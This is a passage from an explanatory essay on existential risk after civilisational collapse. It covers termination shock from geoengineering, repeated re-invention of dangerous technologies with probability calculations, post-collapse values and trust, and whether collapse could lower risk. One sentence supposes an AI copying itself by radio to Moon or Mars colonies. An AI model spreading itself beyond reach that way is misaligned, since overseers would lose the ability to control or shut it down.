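Governments would have strong reasons to continue, but a pandemic or a nuclear war could leave them unable to. The survivors would then face rapid warming while learning to farm without fuel or fertiliser. A few days of extreme heat at the wrong time can ruin a harvest, though food stored in good years could make up for it. The speed of the change might be a worse problem, because farmers would not know which crops would suit the next season's weather and might not have the right seeds even if they did.

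The danger depends on who runs the programme. If a single country does the spraying, a local disaster could interrupt it, but other countries could take over and phase it out slowly. A programme run by a broad coalition would be much harder to stop. Baum and colleagues judge that neither world war would have stopped such a programme, because each left major industrial countries such as the United States largely intact. But a programme that lasted longer could also offset more warming, which would make its eventual failure worse. If a nuclear war caused the failure, smoke from burning cities would first cool the Earth, and rapid warming would follow as the smoke and the sprayed particles cleared.

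Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction. They describe their discussion as exploratory and say almost nothing is understood about how a society that had already collapsed would cope. They also acknowledge that people might adapt and build a stronger civilisation than before.

The risk-factor formula shows how this possibility affects the decision to start. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a collapse while the programme is running, and that sudden warming would raise the survivors' chance of dying out from 10 to 20 per cent. The programme then adds:

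0.05 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.005

Climate engineering would reduce the overall risk of extinction only if it cut the risk from ordinary climate change by more than half a percentage point. *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Scientific American's summary of the research for general readers, likewise says that whether climate engineering is a good idea depends partly on how likely other catastrophes are.

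The physics of this scenario is well supported. Particles from Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the Earth by about half a degree, and the effect wore off within a few years. The rest of the scenario is much less certain. No government runs such a programme yet, and the collapse would have to be large enough to stop every country from spraying but still leave people alive for the warming to harm. According to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, researchers disagree about how serious and how manageable an interruption would be. The paper lists possible knock-on effects such as the failure of a major Atlantic current and the release of carbon from thawing ground. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) calls for rigorous study of such dangers because the unforeseen consequences could be dramatic.

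### Inventing the same dangers again

If survivors did rebuild, they would eventually regain the ability to destroy themselves. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord describes the present as part of a uniquely dangerous period in human history, which began with the atomic bomb. A society that collapsed partway through this period would have to go through it again from the start.

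Let r be the chance that people destroy themselves during one passage through these inventions. Their chance of surviving it is 1 − r. If they go through n passages, and the risk is the same each time and independent of what happened before, their chance of surviving all of them is (1 − r)^n. The chance that one of the passages ends in extinction is therefore:

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 10 per cent and n at 5, this gives:

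1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

A 10 per cent risk of extinction, which people might accept once, becomes a 41 per cent risk after five passages through the same danger. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) extends this reasoning, noting that extinction is eventually inevitable if its chance is fixed in every period. It suggests that self-sufficient colonies on the Moon or Mars could resettle the Earth after a disaster. Such colonies would help against a plague or a nuclear war, but less against an AI that could copy itself to them by radio.

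Equal risks are a strong assumption, because each attempt would change the conditions for the next. If people learned enough from every collapse to halve the risk, it would be 10 per cent the first time, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. The total risk would be about 18 per cent over five attempts, and only about 19 per cent over an endless series. If the risk instead rose by five points each time, from 10 to 30 per cent, the total over five attempts would be about 68 per cent.

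Independence is an equally strong assumption. The figure of 10 per cent may stand for uncertainty about what the world is like. Perhaps there is an even chance that dangerous inventions carry a 20 per cent risk every time and an even chance that they carry none. The average is still 10 per cent, but the total after five passages is:

0.5 × (1 − 0.8^5) ≈ 0.34

The total is lower than 41 per cent because every passage people survive is evidence that they live in the safer kind of world.

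People might also need only one success. Say that each passage has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, a 20 per cent chance of ending in another collapse and recovery, and a 70 per cent chance of ending in lasting safety. If x is the total chance of extinction, then:

x = 0.10 + 0.20x, so x = 0.125

The possibility of further collapses then adds only 2.5 percentage points to the risk of a single passage. The 41 per cent figure depends on civilisation collapsing repeatedly without ever becoming safe.

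Some models produce repeated collapses. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten imagined futures over 1,000 years. In their model, a civilisation collapses when it runs out of resources or a random disaster strikes, then restarts after a pause with part of its original stock. In a future called "Wild West", a fragmented and competitive society starts with 700 units of resources and uses 1.5 a year, so it collapses after about 467 years. After 70 inactive years, it restarts with a tenth of its original stock, which lasts only 47 years. Even without random disasters, these settings produce five collapses in the 1,000 years, or three if each restart begins with 35 per cent of the original stock.

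Blanco and colleagues found that the rate of resource use and the share of resources restored after a collapse usually mattered most across the ten futures. They chose these numbers to fit the stories and say the numbers are not based on observation. Every collapse in the model ends in recovery, even one caused by what they call an existential hazard, so the simulation can illustrate how often people might have to rebuild but not how likely they are to survive.

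*Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, whose writer had built an earlier model of this kind, acknowledges in its discussion that sensible modelling is "extremely hard". Rebuilding might get harder each time, for instance because people eventually ran out of technical knowledge left by earlier civilisations. That would mean longer gaps between passages, and perhaps fewer passages.

### What kind of society would rebuild

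Haydn Belfield, who has studied global risks at Cambridge, summarises his book chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* in a comment on A Happier World's video script. He considers it unlikely that a collapse would lead to extinction or be permanent, although neither can be ruled out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

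Avoiding self-destruction takes cooperation. Countries that agree to limit a weapon have to let inspectors in, or at least believe one another's promises. William MacAskill expects that people after a global catastrophe would be less trusting and less cooperative, and that democracy would be less common. If he is right, their r might be higher than ours even with the same technologies.

The evidence on trust is mixed. In 2016 Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies of people in more than 40 countries who had lived through war. Those exposed to violence tended to be more active in their communities and to behave more generously afterwards. But there were signs that they favoured their own group, which might help a village rebuild without making it more willing to trust a rival state. The studies also concern wars that left most of the world intact.

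Democracy might survive better than MacAskill fears. Australia, New Zealand and Uruguay are democracies in the southern hemisphere, where a nuclear winter would probably be milder. Survivors elsewhere could also read about elections and courts, so they wouldn't have to invent them as their ancestors did.

One reader who answered the question in *Odds of recovering values after collapse* guessed that, out of 100 recovered worlds, 50 would have worse values than ours, 20 similar values and 30 better ones. The reader said this was more pessimistic than their real view, and expected most modern values to survive if fewer than 99 per cent of people died. The numbers are guesses, but even this pessimistic answer includes a large chance of improvement.

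A commenter on *Irrecoverable collapse* worries that a collapse could lead to global totalitarianism or to worse values in the AI systems that people later build. Another replies that a worldwide dictatorship would need advanced technology and a highly organised society, so people would already have largely recovered. That is a good answer to the fear that collapse would lead directly to global tyranny, but a recovered society could still be more open to tyranny because of values it formed during the hard years. Belfield's question is therefore reasonable, but nobody yet has the evidence to answer it.

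### How a collapse could lower the risk

The example at the start of this section assumed that people faced no risk of extinction unless civilisation collapsed. If they face a large risk anyway, a collapse could reduce it. Suppose that a civilisation that never collapses has a 15 per cent chance of destroying itself with new technology, and one that collapses has a 10 per cent chance of dying out by any route. With a 5 per cent chance of collapse, the total is:

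0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1475

This is slightly below 15 per cent, so on these numbers collapse would be a security factor. It would still kill billions of people, which is reason enough to prevent it.

A collapse could lower the risk by disabling the means of self-destruction. If it stopped the industry that AI depends on, nobody could build or run a superintelligence until that industry restarted. The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons, because thousands already exist and would work for some years without new factories. In the first decades, a collapse would probably reduce the danger from AI more than the danger from nuclear war.

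A collapse would also delay dangerous inventions, but a delay reduces the total risk only if people end up handling them better. The delay itself adds little risk. At Rodriguez's natural extinction rate of one in 870,000 a year, 1,000 years would add about 0.1 per cent. The survivors might use that time to develop wiser institutions, or they might spend it struggling to grow food and be no better prepared when the same inventions arrive.

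Knowledge that survived a collapse could help or harm the people rebuilding afterward. In 1942 the physicists of the Manhattan Project did not know whether an atomic bomb would work. People with access to our libraries would know that it does, which might lead them to try sooner. But they would also know what such weapons had done, and could agree on limits before anyone built one.

There is some evidence that disasters and narrow escapes teach caution. Within a year of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But many people hoped the First World War would be the last, and a worse one began only 21 years after it ended.

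People also forget lessons over time. After a tsunami in 1933, the Japanese village of Aneyoshi put up a stone warning people not to build homes below it. The villagers obeyed, and the tsunami of 2011 stopped short of their houses. Elsewhere on the same coast, people had built below similar stones, some less than a century old and others a few centuries old. By Rodriguez's estimates, a warning from the survivors of a collapse might have to last thousands of years, until their descendants regained the technology it warned about.
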